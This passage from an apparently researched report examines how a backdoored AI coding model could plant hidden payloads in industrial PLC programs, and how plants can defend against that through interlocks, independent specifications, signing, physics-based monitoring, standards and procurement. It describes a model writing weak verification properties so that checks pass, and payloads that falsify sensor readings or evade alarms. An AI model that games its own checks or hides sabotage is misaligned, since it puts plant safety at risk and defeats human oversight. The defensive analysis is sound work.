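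SemaPLC had the highest pass rates even though it doesn't use a model checker while writing code. It reviews the program against a checklist, compiles it and runs it with test inputs. The comparison used formal verification only to judge the result. SemaPLC took about 71 seconds per task, compared with 454 for Agents4PLC, which runs a model checker while writing code. SemaPLC's developers, who work at Midea and the robot maker KUKA, ran the comparison themselves, and the systems had different retry limits.

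A program can pass a system's own checks and still behave incorrectly. Chen and colleagues rebuilt SemaPLC with GPT-4o and ran it on their own tasks. It accepted 75 programs, 6 of which failed their scan-by-scan comparison.

Kim and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from four such systems when the programs had to control a simulated plant. They adapted one of the systems, Agents4PLC, to use GPT-5.5. Among programs that passed a basic check of format and connections, 49 per cent of those from the adapted system failed their task or broke a safety rule, compared with 39 per cent of those GPT-5.5 wrote on its own. The adaptation may not show Agents4PLC at its best, but the result suggests that a verification loop can use up effort on properties that have little to do with whether the machine works.

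None of these studies used a model known to have been tampered with, so their pass rates are evidence about ordinary mistakes and don't show how many deliberate payloads the systems would stop.

### Who writes the specification

Many engineers find formal properties difficult to write, so Agents4PLC has a language model write them if the user supplies none. The model bases them on the user's request, industry standards and general safety requirements. A tampered model would therefore control both the program and the properties used to check it. For the tank, the model could write a property that excludes the conditions in which its payload is active. It could also write one that is true of any program, such as that the valve is always either open or closed. The checker would then produce a valid proof that doesn't show the program is safe.

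A sound model can produce the same result by accident. In the failed gripper handover that Kim and colleagues described, the program passed because the same misunderstanding had affected both the code and the properties it was checked against.

People also write faulty properties. Before SemaPLC's developers ran their comparison, PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks and found defects in the specifications of 43. The defects included wrong constants, contradictions and properties that were always true. After a further review, the team had revised 53 tasks, or 45 per cent. Researchers had published these tasks specifically for testing verified code, so engineers at a busy plant are unlikely to do much better on their first attempt.

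The best protection is to keep the specification independent of the coding tool. Engineers can write the properties from the plant's hazard analysis before they ask a model for any code. The 90 per cent limit should come from the tank's design documents, because a limit copied from the generated program would confirm whatever number the model had chosen. Engineers should also store the properties where the coding tool cannot edit them, because Dantas's method assumes that the attacker cannot change the properties or the checker.

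Engineers don't always have to write temporal logic themselves. PLCverif, an open-source checker developed at the particle physics laboratory CERN, provides sentence templates with blanks for the conditions. For the tank, an engineer would enter "level is at least 90 per cent" as the condition and "valve is closed" as the required result. A language model could also translate a plain sentence into a formula. That model should come from a different source than the one that wrote the code, and an engineer should read the formula to confirm that it means what was intended.

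The specification itself needs testing. Kim and colleagues wrote 542 faulty programs to test the rules in their simulated plant, and each program triggered the rule it was designed to break. An engineer could do the same on a small scale by copying the tank program, changing 90 to 96 and running the checker. If the checker still reports a proof, the property is too weak or the tool is checking the wrong thing. This test takes a few minutes and would expose a property that is true of every program, whether an attacker wrote it deliberately or a colleague wrote it by mistake.

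### State explosion and industrial use

The number of possible states grows quickly with the size of a program, a problem known as state explosion. Each on-off variable doubles the number, so 30 such variables give more than a billion combinations. Adding a 32-bit counter for running hours to the tank program would increase its possible states from 202 to about 868 billion.

These totals somewhat exaggerate the difficulty, because a program cannot reach most of the combinations and a solver can handle many states at once. The kind of arithmetic a program uses often matters more than the number of states. Dantas's tool found every payload in a set of 310 small programs, half of them harmful, that used only on-off values and whole numbers. It raised no false alarms and took a median time of 70 milliseconds. The same tool had run out of time on nonlinear arithmetic in the water treatment programs.

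Engineers can make a large program easier to check by verifying one block at a time, but this can miss faults that arise when blocks interact. They can also treat a range of similar values as a single state. *SoK* warns that dividing a continuous quantity too coarsely can hide real attacks, while dividing it too finely can produce attacks that are physically impossible. It found no agreed way to choose the right level of detail, and researchers have mostly relied on experience.

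No published figure appears to exist for the share of industrial control code that has been formally verified. The known examples show that industrial use is possible but not that it is common, and most come from organisations with unusually strong reasons to do it. CERN has used PLCverif in production since 2019, according to *ESBMC-Arduino*. *SoK* lists PLC programs at Canada's Darlington nuclear power station, and reports that Beckhoff's TwinCAT 3 programming software includes safety verification.

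Limited tools are one obstacle to proving that control code meets its safety requirements. *SoK* found that several open-source checkers no longer had support, and that PLCverif, the main one still maintained, was designed for Siemens programs. Vendors' versions of the programming languages differ, and before Dantas extended the checker, it could not read about 95 per cent of the water treatment programs. A company may also have nobody who knows how to write a property or interpret a counterexample.

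A plant with limited time could start with its interlocks, the rules that prevent dangerous combinations such as an open inlet valve on a full tank. Interlocks are often short and mostly on-off logic, which suits model checkers, and engineers usually know what each interlock should do. The proof must cover every other part of the program that can set the same outputs, since a payload elsewhere could reopen a valve that a correct interlock had just closed.

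## Safeguards inside the plant

Suppose a payload has passed every review and test, and an engineer has downloaded it to the tank's PLC. It can now run the pump regardless of the tank's level and send a normal reading to the operators' screen. It cannot change equipment that the PLC doesn't control, so the potential damage depends on how much of the tank's protection is outside the PLC.

A recent attack shows why protection inside the control program is not enough. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026) describes intruders who downloaded an altered project file to a controller at a US site. The file kept the rest of the process running but added logic that overrode the instructions for staying within safe limits. The agencies also found changes that disabled shutdown and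 alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without operators being warned. These intruders came in over the internet, but a payload from a coding tool could also override or disable any interlock in the same program.

### Hard-wired interlocks and physical limits

A hard-wired interlock uses electrical wiring instead of software to prevent a dangerous action. For the tank, an electrician could mount a float switch at 95 per cent and run the pump's power circuit through it:

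pump runs = PLC commands it on AND high-level switch is closed

When the water lifts the float, the switch opens and the pump loses power, whatever the program commands. A broken wire also cuts the power, so the pump stops instead of flooding the room. The switch can also send the PLC an alarm signal, but stopping the pump must not depend on the PLC, because a payload could ignore the signal.

Some protections need no electricity. An overflow pipe works if it can carry water away as fast as the pump delivers it. A vessel that can withstand the pump's highest pressure won't burst because the pump runs too long, and a mechanical stop can keep a valve from opening too far. Wyman argues in *Consider the consequences* that attacks on control systems start in software but do their worst harm in the physical world, so protections there can reduce the risk significantly.

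The plant could add a delay relay to stop a payload from wearing out the pump with frequent starts. If the relay blocks any restart until five minutes after the pump stops, the pump can start at most about 12 times an hour. A simple counter on the motor circuit would also show an unusual number of starts, even if the PLC reported a normal number.

All of these devices protect against harm that an engineer foresaw. A payload that spoiled a product while staying inside every limit would get past them. They also need maintenance, because a float can stick, and a technician who bridges a switch during a repair can forget to remove the bridge.

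### The arithmetic of independent layers

Engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how many safeguards a hazard needs. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, a report from Idaho National Laboratory, set out the calculation and give the overfilling of a storage tank as an example of its use. The engineer estimates how often something starts the accident, then multiplies by the probability that each layer fails when the plant needs it:

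accident frequency = starting frequency × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2 × ...

Suppose that ordinary faults, such as a stuck level sensor, would dangerously overfill the tank 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. Each of these occasions is a demand on the high-level switch. If the switch fails on demand with probability 0.005, the expected rate of overflows is:

0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year

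That is one overflow in 2,000 years. The switch's failure probability depends on both the device and how often someone tests it. If the switch sticks about once in 100 years and a technician tests it annually, a fault goes unnoticed for six months on average. The switch is then out of action 0.5% of the time (0.01 faults per year × 0.5 years = 0.005). Testing it every six months would halve that figure.

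Multiplying the numbers is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make another more likely. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) notes that IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industry, strongly recommends separating these systems completely from the ordinary controls, including sensors, computers, valves, motors and even power supplies. In the reactor the paper studies, overflow protection has its own level sensor and shutdown valve. Such separation makes independence a reasonable assumption for random equipment faults.

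### Why the calculation fails for a payload

Random faults seldom happen together, but an attacker can make them happen together. A payload can also create the demand itself. Suppose that one tries to overfill the tank once a year:

| Situation | Demands a year | Chance that protection fails | Expected overflows a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary faults, working controls | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
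| Payload in the controls, hard-wired switch | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Payloads in both the control and safety programs | 1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

With the hard-wired switch in place, the payload makes an overflow ten times as likely, but the expected rate is still one every 200 years. In practice, engineers would probably also investigate after the first unexplained shutdown. The switch protects the tank so well because whatever tampered with the program could not have altered the switch too.

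The last row could apply if a programmable safety system replaces the switch and the same tampered tool wrote its program. If STBack's average success rate of 82.92 per cent applied independently to the control and safety programs, both would contain payloads 69 per cent of the time. The attack would still be harder because the two payloads would have to act at the same moment, but 0.005 would no longer be a sensible estimate of the chance that the protection fails.

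Routine testing might not reveal the payload. If the payload disables the protection only when its trigger is present, a technician who raises the level to 95 per cent in each yearly test will still see the pump stop.

Tantawy and colleagues extended LOPA to include attacks. They point out that even well-separated control and safety systems often exchange data over a network link, which an attacker in one system can use to reach the other. In their testbed, they estimated a 3.3 per cent chance that an attacker could compromise the control system directly. An attacker who had already compromised the safety system would have a 28 per cent chance of reaching the control system through the link. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to assign such probabilities, so the method is more useful than these estimates.

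One of their results is that better hardware cannot make up for poor security beyond a certain point. A simplified version for the tank shows why. Suppose that the plant accepts 0.0005 overflows a year, that ordinary faults make 0.1 demands a year, and that r is the chance of a hardware failure in the protection and s the chance that an attacker has disabled it. For small values:

0.1 × (r + s) ≤ 0.0005, so r + s ≤ 0.005

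If s is 0.005 or more, no switch is reliable enough to meet the target. Tantawy and colleagues also treat direct attacks on the two systems as independent, with the network link as the only connection between the systems. A coding tool that wrote both systems' programs would connect them even without that link, so the formula would need another term.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often coding tools are tampered with, so a more elaborate formula would not help. Wright and colleagues reviewed six methods of hazard analysis and found that all six assume that safeguards work and that nobody can alter them. They also found that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) leaves out the supply chain, through which a tampered tool would reach a plant. They recommend giving more weight to the severity of the consequences than to an estimated probability.

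Some analyses check that no single failure can cause an unacceptable accident and stop there, a practice Langner (2017) criticises. An engineer who asks what would happen if another critical part failed at the same time may be told that the question is out of scope. Payloads make that question important because attackers do target protection systems, as the Triton attack showed.

### Separate tools, people and sources

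The chance that both programs contain a payload is:

P(both) = P(control program) × P(safety program, given a payload in the control program)

The second factor is large when the two programs share something an attacker could have altered. Plants should therefore develop control logic and safety logic with separate tools, people and sources of information, and check for anything the two still have in common.

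Separate tools need to use separate models, but products from different vendors may share the same one. A plant could avoid this problem by having engineers write the safety program without a language model. Safety programs are often fairly short, so this may take little time. Rockwell's copilot already has a similar rule for safety-related code.

The people should be separate because one engineer might upload the same poisoned instruction file to both tools, or accept the same plausible explanation twice. They also need separate computers. *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattack*, by the safety consultancy exida, identifies shared engineering workstations, laptops and login details as common ways for one attack to defeat both control and safety functions. It also warns that an attacker may be able to bypass safety-critical components from an operator's workstation.

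The two teams' source information is the hardest thing to keep separate, because both teams have to describe the same tank. If both take its height from the same doctored drawing, both programs will have the wrong limit, even if the teams have had no contact. The safety team should work from the hazard analysis and check the important dimensions on the equipment.

Many plants may not know how independent their systems are. Onshus, Bodsberg and colleagues (2023), in *ICT security and independence*, studied offshore installations for Norway's petroleum safety regulator. Norwegian rules require the process safety system to work independently of other systems and to have two independent levels of protection. The researchers had the impression that systematic analyses of dependencies were generally missing, and they concluded that the industry had not sufficiently documented that its systems were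 independent. Their report is a translation of one from 2021, before current AI coding agents existed. A plant that now uses one of these agents to write both its control and safety programs has added a dependency that an older analysis would not include.

### Signed downloads and known-good copies

A digital signature lets a controller check who approved a program and whether anyone has changed it since. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and the controller verifies it with the matching public key. An ordinary checksum is weaker because anyone who alters the program can calculate a new one.

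How well code signing protects a controller depends on how it is implemented. Nozomi Networks' *Backdooring CODESYS Applications via Vulnerability Chaining* describes flaws that let someone with a maintenance account replace the program on controllers that run CODESYS software. Signing was optional, and even where a plant used it, another flaw exposed material that an attacker could use to bypass it. CODESYS has fixed the flaws and now requires signing by default before a controller will accept or run code.

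A signature does not show that a program is safe. If the engineering workstation signs whatever the engineer compiles, it will sign a payload too. The signature would be more useful if someone other than the author held the key and signed only after independent tests. The controller would then reject a correction that somebody added after testing, including one from an AI assistant, but it would still accept a payload that the tests missed.

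Comparing the PLC's program with a known-good copy has the same weakness. The FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury advise engineers to validate the project before turning a controller's switch to "Run", because that setting locks in whatever program is loaded. They also recommend checking reusable blocks and input and output settings, and making sure a backup contains no malicious logic before restoring it.

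A plant that keeps copies of its controller code can make them more useful by saving old versions and recording which tests each one passed and which tools helped write it. The last version from before the plant adopted an AI tool would be especially valuable. If a problem appears later, engineers can compare versions to find when the suspicious logic was added and which other controllers received it.

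### Checking readings against physics

A payload can falsify a reading, but it can't change how much water a pump puts into a tank. A separate computer can use this to check whether the reported level makes sense:

expected change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ tank volume

Suppose the tank holds 50 cubic metres, with 20 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 8 flowing out. In 15 minutes, the level should rise by (20 − 8) × 0.25 ÷ 50 = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. If a payload keeps the reported level at 58 per cent, the gap between the expected and reported levels grows steadily. The alarm, if set at 3 points, would sound after seven and a half minutes. The tank would take about another hour and a half to overflow, so an operator would have time to stop the pump.

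The monitor has to receive the flow readings directly from the meters. If they come through the PLC, a payload can falsify them to match the false level readings. If the payload can't control the flow readings, this check could defeat a simple Stuxnet-style replay of old level readings.

Small measurement errors limit how sensitive the monitor can be. An inflow meter that reads 2 per cent high adds an imaginary 0.4 cubic metres an hour to the calculation, or 19 percentage points of level in a day. To avoid constant false alarms, the monitor might restart its calculation every hour. However, a patient attacker could then falsify the level by 2 points an hour without reaching the 3-point alarm, and the error would grow to 40 points in 20 hours. A second level sensor would catch this, because its errors do not normally accumulate as those in the calculation do.

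This kind of monitoring works however well the payload is hidden in the code, but only once the payload affects something the monitor measures. That may be soon enough for a tank where conditions change slowly, but a press that closes in under a second needs a guard or a hard-wired stop.

### The August 2026 advisory

In their August advisory on Siemens controllers, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend seven groups of protective measures, mainly against outsiders, and list signs of an attack. The table shows how this advice would work against a payload that an authorised engineer downloads.

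| Measure | Would it stop the payload? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| List controllers and engineering workstations, and check firmware versions | No | The payload is in the control logic, although the list helps to find affected controllers afterwards |
| Install security patches | No | The payload doesn't need a flaw in the controller |
| Remove controllers from the internet and separate networks | Mostly no | The PLC can run the payload without a connection |
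| Restrict access with passwords, write protection and multifactor authentication | No | The engineer has permission to download the program |
| Allow only approved software on engineering workstations | Sometimes | This can block a malicious package, but not an approved coding tool |
| Watch network traffic and look for changes without a work order | Rarely | A planned download looks normal, unless it changes something outside the work order |
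| Check ladder logic for changes | Sometimes | A reviewer may question a change that nobody requested |
| Disable unused services and limit connections | No | The payload arrives through a service that the plant needs |
| Ask Siemens for advice on each model | Not directly | The advice mainly concerns settings and patches |

Network isolation and passwords still help against intruders, and they could also block a payload that needs outside instructions or tries to send data out of the plant. But a plant could follow almost all of the advisory and still run a payload from its own coding tool.

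The advisory suggests enabling Siemens's "know-how protection", which restricts access to the code inside a block. This protects a company's designs and makes tampering harder, but it could also make a payload harder to find, because a customer without the password can't read the block to check it. Before accepting a protected block, the customer should ask the supplier for access to the code or for evidence of an independent review.

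### Manual operation and recovery

When engineers suspect a payload, they may have to run the plant without the PLC. CISA, FBI, EPA and DOE's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* advises plants to maintain and practise manual operation, and to routinely test backups, standby systems and fail-safe mechanisms. For the tank, a selector switch could disconnect the PLC and let an operator run the pump while watching a gauge on the tank wall. The high-level switch should stay in the circuit in both selector positions, because an operator can also overfill the tank.

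The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) recommends developing and testing plans to isolate OT during an attack. Isolation can cut off an intruder, but a payload already in the PLC will keep running. Staff also need to know how to stop the controller and whether stopping it leaves the process in a safe state. They may also have to run the plant in isolation for a long time. The US government advises operators of critical infrastructure to prepare for weeks to months of isolated operation, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site.

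The latest backup may also contain the payload, so engineers should look for a version from before the suspected tampering, review it again and test it on a spare controller. If the plant has changed its equipment since then, parts of the old program may need rewriting. Engineers should do any rewriting without the suspect coding tool and keep a copy of the harmful program for investigators.

Some processes can't be operated manually. A person can fill a tank by hand but may not be able to keep a fast chemical reaction stable. For such processes, the fallback is a safe shutdown, and the plant needs enough stored product or spare capacity to cope with the stoppage.

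### Costs in an old plant

A high-level switch and a restart-delay relay are usually among the cheapest additions. In an old plant, the labour may cost more than the parts, because someone has to drain the tank, fit the switch and run new cable during a planned outage. An overflow pipe is easy to include in a new tank but harder to add later. It also needs somewhere safe to discharge, which is simple to arrange for clean water but expensive for a toxic liquid.

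A full safety instrumented system costs far more because it needs its own sensors, logic and valves, plus regular testing. The cost of separate development is mainly continuing labour. A small water utility may have only one control engineer, so it might hire an outsider to write or check the safety logic. This would add little independence unless the outsider used different tools and worked from the hazard analysis.

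Signing can be expensive where controllers are too old to check a signature. ISACA's *Securing Legacy OT Systems in the Modern Threat Environment* calls cost the greatest barrier to security in critical infrastructure, with device replacement the main expense. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* reports that upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original, sometimes plus licence fees. Operators also have to train staff and manage digital certificates, and some fear that an expired certificate could block a critical safety message. Those findings concern signed network messages, but signed programs need much of the same administration.

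As a cheaper alternative, a plant with old controllers could have a second person check each approved file's hash on a separate computer before the download, and return the controller's key to "Run" after it. This relies on people following the procedure, and a compromised workstation could still send a different program from the one they checked. Reading the program back from the controller and comparing it with the approved version would reduce that risk.

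Keeping known-good copies costs little once a plant has them, but some old plants may no longer have the source code for programs that have run for decades. Recovering and documenting it could take weeks. Physics-based monitoring is affordable if the tank already has suitable flow meters; otherwise the plant has to buy and calibrate them. In either case, someone has to investigate the alarms.

Old plants may be easier to operate by hand because many still have hand valves, local gauges and staff who remember how to run the process without a computer. Maintaining that equipment and practising with it regularly would probably cost much less than restoring manual operation after an upgrade had removed it.

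## Procurement, official guidance and law

A plant has the most influence over the vendor of an AI coding tool before buying the tool. Once engineers depend on it, the vendor has less reason to explain where the model came from or to promise notice of changes. Official guidance and law can strengthen the buyer's position, but most rules for control software predate the use of language models to write it.

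### What to ask a vendor

The buyer first needs to know which model writes the code, and the product's name may not show this. Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. A vendor should name the original model, everyone who has fine-tuned it, any adapters, and where the finished model runs. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other government agencies, also advises operators to ask OT vendors about the supply chain of their AI models.

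CISA and its partners recommend requesting a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a product. They note that its minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software, although a G7 working group has discussed additions. A minimal SBOM could therefore name a model and its supplier without mentioning the training data. For a coding tool, a useful SBOM would also list each round of fine-tuning and the libraries the tool searches. If someone later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the operator could then check whether its tool used that dataset. The SBOM would not reveal the poisoned example itself, because the dataset containing it would be listed under its usual name.

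Vendors can document fine-tuning data much more easily than pre-training data, which another company may have collected. An operator could ask who supplied the PLC examples used for fine-tuning, who reviewed them and whether they included customers' projects. The last question also matters for confidentiality, because CISA and its partners warn that logic diagrams and other engineering data stay useful to attackers for a long time.

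If the model runs on the plant's own computers, the operator can ask for signed weights and check the signature before loading them. The delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that it already verifies model files by their hashes, accepts only secure file formats and treats the model's output as untrusted (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Signatures and hashes protect only against changes made after the vendor issues them.

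A cloud customer has no model file to check, but can ask the vendor to record the exact model version with every block of generated code. If a version later proves to be compromised, engineers would know which programs to recheck.

A hosted model can also change suddenly, and earlier test results may not apply to the new version. The agencies want vendors to tell customers about any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This wouldn't cover every update, so an operator should also ask for notice of all updates and the right to keep using one version until engineers have commissioned the project.

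The agencies also recommend that contracts specify when operators can disable AI features, and that operators ask whether a product can work without constant access to the vendor's cloud. A plant could then turn the assistant off while engineers work on safety logic, or across the whole site after an incident. It should test turning the assistant off before signing the contract, in case the engineering software depends on it more than the vendor admits.

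A small water utility is unlikely to get special terms from Siemens, but it probably has more influence over its integrator. Its contract with the integrator could require the integrator to disclose which AI tools it used, mark generated code in the version history and pass on any warnings from the vendor.

### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance is voluntary and comes from agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of them, the NSA (2025), summarises part of the advice as adding AI to operational technology only when clear benefits outweigh the risks.

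The document's firmest statement is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for OT. The agencies' reason is that models are unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They warn separately about tampering, including prompt injection, data poisoning and manipulated models.

They do not explain whether writing a program counts as making a safety decision. A model that chooses the level at which a pump stops has arguably made one, even if the plant acts on it only months later. But the surrounding text is mainly about false information reaching plant staff. A cautious operator could keep language models away from the safety instrumented system and have an engineer set every limit in the ordinary controls.

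The agencies recommend testing AI systems first on dedicated test equipment and then on more realistic non-production systems, including hardware in the loop. They say an operator should move a system into production for further tests only after sufficient testing. They advise against letting AI actively control equipment without human involvement. Where AI is "actively updating control logic", they call for safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state that give people a chance to intervene.

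That advice on updating control logic is the closest the document comes to addressing AI-written controller programs. The agencies also expect devices with AI for "engineering and modifying control", and warn that a secretive vendor could hide functions that change normal engineering workflows. They do not explain anywhere in the 25 pages how to review, test or approve a model-written program. Their table of uses places language models mostly on business networks and simpler predictive models closer to the machines, and their worked example is a system that predicts generator failures. But at a trade fair that same year, Siemens demonstrated a copilot that writes PLC code.

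Some of the advice doesn't transfer well to generated code. The agencies want plants to return to non-AI systems when an AI system's output falls below a set standard, which makes sense for a model that helps run the process. But a generated program keeps running after the engineer closes the coding tool, so the plant would need an older program to return to. The agencies' advice to log AI activity under its own identity, separate from any user or machine, transfers easily. An engineering team could do this for every change a model makes to a project.

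The agencies acknowledge that international AI standards mostly suit office IT, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. They list three documents from the European standards body ETSI, including one on data supply chain security, and leave operators to judge how well these apply to OT.

### Rules for development and change

The main rules for industrial software set no separate requirements for code that a language model wrote. It has to meet the same requirements as any other code, and those depend on who wrote the code and where it will run.

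| Rule | Who has to follow it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443-4-1 | Makers of industrial control products, if a customer or regulator requires it | 2018 edition |
| IEC 61508 | Developers of safety-related systems, on the same condition | 2010 edition |
| IEC 61511 | Process plants with safety instrumented systems, on the same condition | 2016 edition, amended in 2017 |
| NERC CIP | Owners and operators of the US bulk power system | Change and supply-chain rules took effect in October 2022, and further rules for smaller sites in April 2026 |
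| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Companies that sell connected products in the EU | Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 |

IEC 62443-4-1 covers how a company develops secure control products. It requires the company to analyse threats, review code, control components from outside suppliers and have security tests done by people with some independence from the developers. A library block that a controller maker wrote with a model would be subject to all of these requirements. But the standard doesn't cover the program that an engineer at a plant writes with the finished product. A vendor's certificate is therefore evidence about how the vendor built its engineering software, but not much evidence about the code that the software's assistant will produce for a customer.

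Other parts of the IEC 62443 series apply to integrators and plants. Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that a plant following the series should have little risk from embedded AI, because the plant divides its network into zones and allows only approved communication between them. This is a good defense against an AI feature that tries to send data out of the plant, but it doesn't address a payload in an approved download.

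IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, has more specific requirements for software tools. It classifies offline tools by the harm a fault in them could do. Class T3 covers tools whose output can contribute to the executable program, such as compilers, and a model that writes safety logic fits that description. The case for treating the model as a sophisticated text editor and putting it in T1, the least demanding class, is weak because T1 excludes tools whose output can end up in the program. A model that only reviews or tests code would be in T2, since it could miss a fault but not create one.

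The developer of a safety system has to assess how a T3 tool could fail and show that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. This is very difficult to do for a language model. Nobody can specify in advance which program the model should write for each request, and the same request can produce different programs. The standard also requires developers to justify each new version of a tool, which would be a constant burden if the tool were a cloud model that the vendor often updated.

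If evidence of conformity isn't available, IEC 61508 allows the developer to control the effects of the tool's faults instead. For generated code, this would mean treating the model's output as an untrusted draft and relying on independent review, testing and verification. These checks take a lot of work and may cancel out much of the time the model saved.

IEC 61511 applies similar ideas to process plants. Before the process introduces a hazard, a team must assess the safety system, and at least one senior member of that team must come from outside the design project. Later changes to the program need an analysis of their effects and fresh verification. These requirements help guard against a payload, especially one hidden in a late correction. The standard covers safety programs written in limited languages such as ladder diagram. A plant that had a model write safety logic in Structured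 Text, a more flexible language, might have to meet the stricter software requirements of IEC 61508.

Both safety standards emphasise independence between people and between systems. The editions listed here predate current coding models, so an assessor who follows them closely could still overlook that one model wrote both the control program and the safety program. Plants should add a check for this to the assessment.

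The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the US power grid, and utilities can be fined for breaking them. CIP-010 requires a utility to record the normal configuration of its more important systems, including custom software, and to authorise and document changes. A utility could reasonably treat control logic as custom software. For the systems with the greatest potential effect on the grid, it must also test changes before they reach production and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

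If a coding tool had inserted a payload, the approved configuration would already contain it, as would other known-good copies. The required tests are meant to confirm that a change hasn't weakened security controls such as passwords and network restrictions, so a program that opened a circuit breaker at the wrong moment could pass them.

CIP-013 requires utilities to have a plan for supply-chain risks when they buy equipment and software for grid control systems. The plan must cover how vendors report security incidents and how the utility verifies the software it receives. A utility could also use the plan to ask vendors where their AI models come from and how they are updated. But the standard doesn't set contract terms or require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts. It may also not cover a coding tool that runs only in a contractor's office, since the tool is not part of the grid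 system the utility is buying. The CIP standards don't apply to factories or waterworks.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network, with some exceptions. From December 2027, manufacturers must assess the security risks of new products before selling them in the EU and manage vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Five years is a short time for industrial equipment. A product already on the market has to meet these requirements only if someone substantially modifies it, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*.

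A machine builder that sells a packaging line with a PLC would be responsible for the security of the whole product, including any control logic that a model wrote. But a factory that writes a program for its own machine isn't selling the program. Much generated control code could therefore fall outside the Act, even when the Act covers both the controller and the coding tool.

Whether the tool is covered depends on how the vendor supplies it. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that software used only through a browser is not itself a covered product, but a cloud service counts as part of an installed product if the manufacturer is responsible for it and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. An AI agent built into engineering software such as TIA Portal would probably meet this test, while a general chatbot in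 a browser would not. The Act also excludes free and open-source software that nobody makes money from, but a vendor that built a free model into a paid product would still be responsible for that product.

The EU Cyber Resilience Act's reporting rules already apply, including to products sold before they took effect. A manufacturer must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product or that a severe incident has affected the product's security. It must submit a fuller report within 72 hours and also inform affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*.

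A poisoned coding tool seems to fit the definition of a severe incident. According to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, the term includes incidents that could introduce malicious code into the product or the user's systems, such as an attack on a manufacturer's update channel. A vendor that discovered a backdoor in its coding model would therefore probably have to report it, even if no payload had yet damaged a plant.

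A reportable incident can be hard to recognise. The 24 hours begin when the manufacturer is reasonably certain, after an initial assessment, that a reportable event has occurred. If customers complain about a wrong pump limit, the vendor may treat it as an ordinary model error, correct it and report nothing. It would have no reason to suspect an attack until it compared complaints from several plants or found the poisoned training data. This is another reason for plants to keep suspicious programs and send them to the vendor, since the same wrong number may appear at other plants.

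### The proposal to bar Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also want to stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for such models (Yeni Şafak, *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*). Plants have no duty to follow these proposals.

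The chairmen compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argue that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because anyone can download, adapt and rename a model and put it in another product. The comparison is especially apt for control code, because a plant could delete a coding model in minutes but might keep running the model's programs for another decade.

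There is much less evidence of danger. The chairmen warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren, who agrees with much of the report, calls its account of the specific security risks "a bit handwavy" and points out that any AI system might have hidden problems. CrowdStrike's results for DeepSeek-R1 give the chairmen some support, but they don't show that anyone planted the weakness. The limits of current backdoor scans apply to models from every country. None of the three companies in the report's case studies, Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer Anysphere, runs power stations or waterworks.

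There is still reason to consider where a developer is based. A government can put pressure on companies under its control, and a state that wanted to prepare attacks on foreign infrastructure would have a motive to tamper with a coding model. CISA and its partners similarly say in their December guidance that foreign companies in general may have to follow their governments' orders against a customer's interests. The operator of a German plant could reasonably have the same concern about an American model.

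Open weights have practical advantages for a plant, wherever they come from. An operator can scan them for triggers and keep one version for years, so test results still apply to the model in use. Keeping one version would also make it easier to meet IEC 61508's requirement to justify each new version. Running the model offline prevents the developer from seeing plant drawings or changing the model remotely. These measures do not remove a backdoor that was in the weights from the start.

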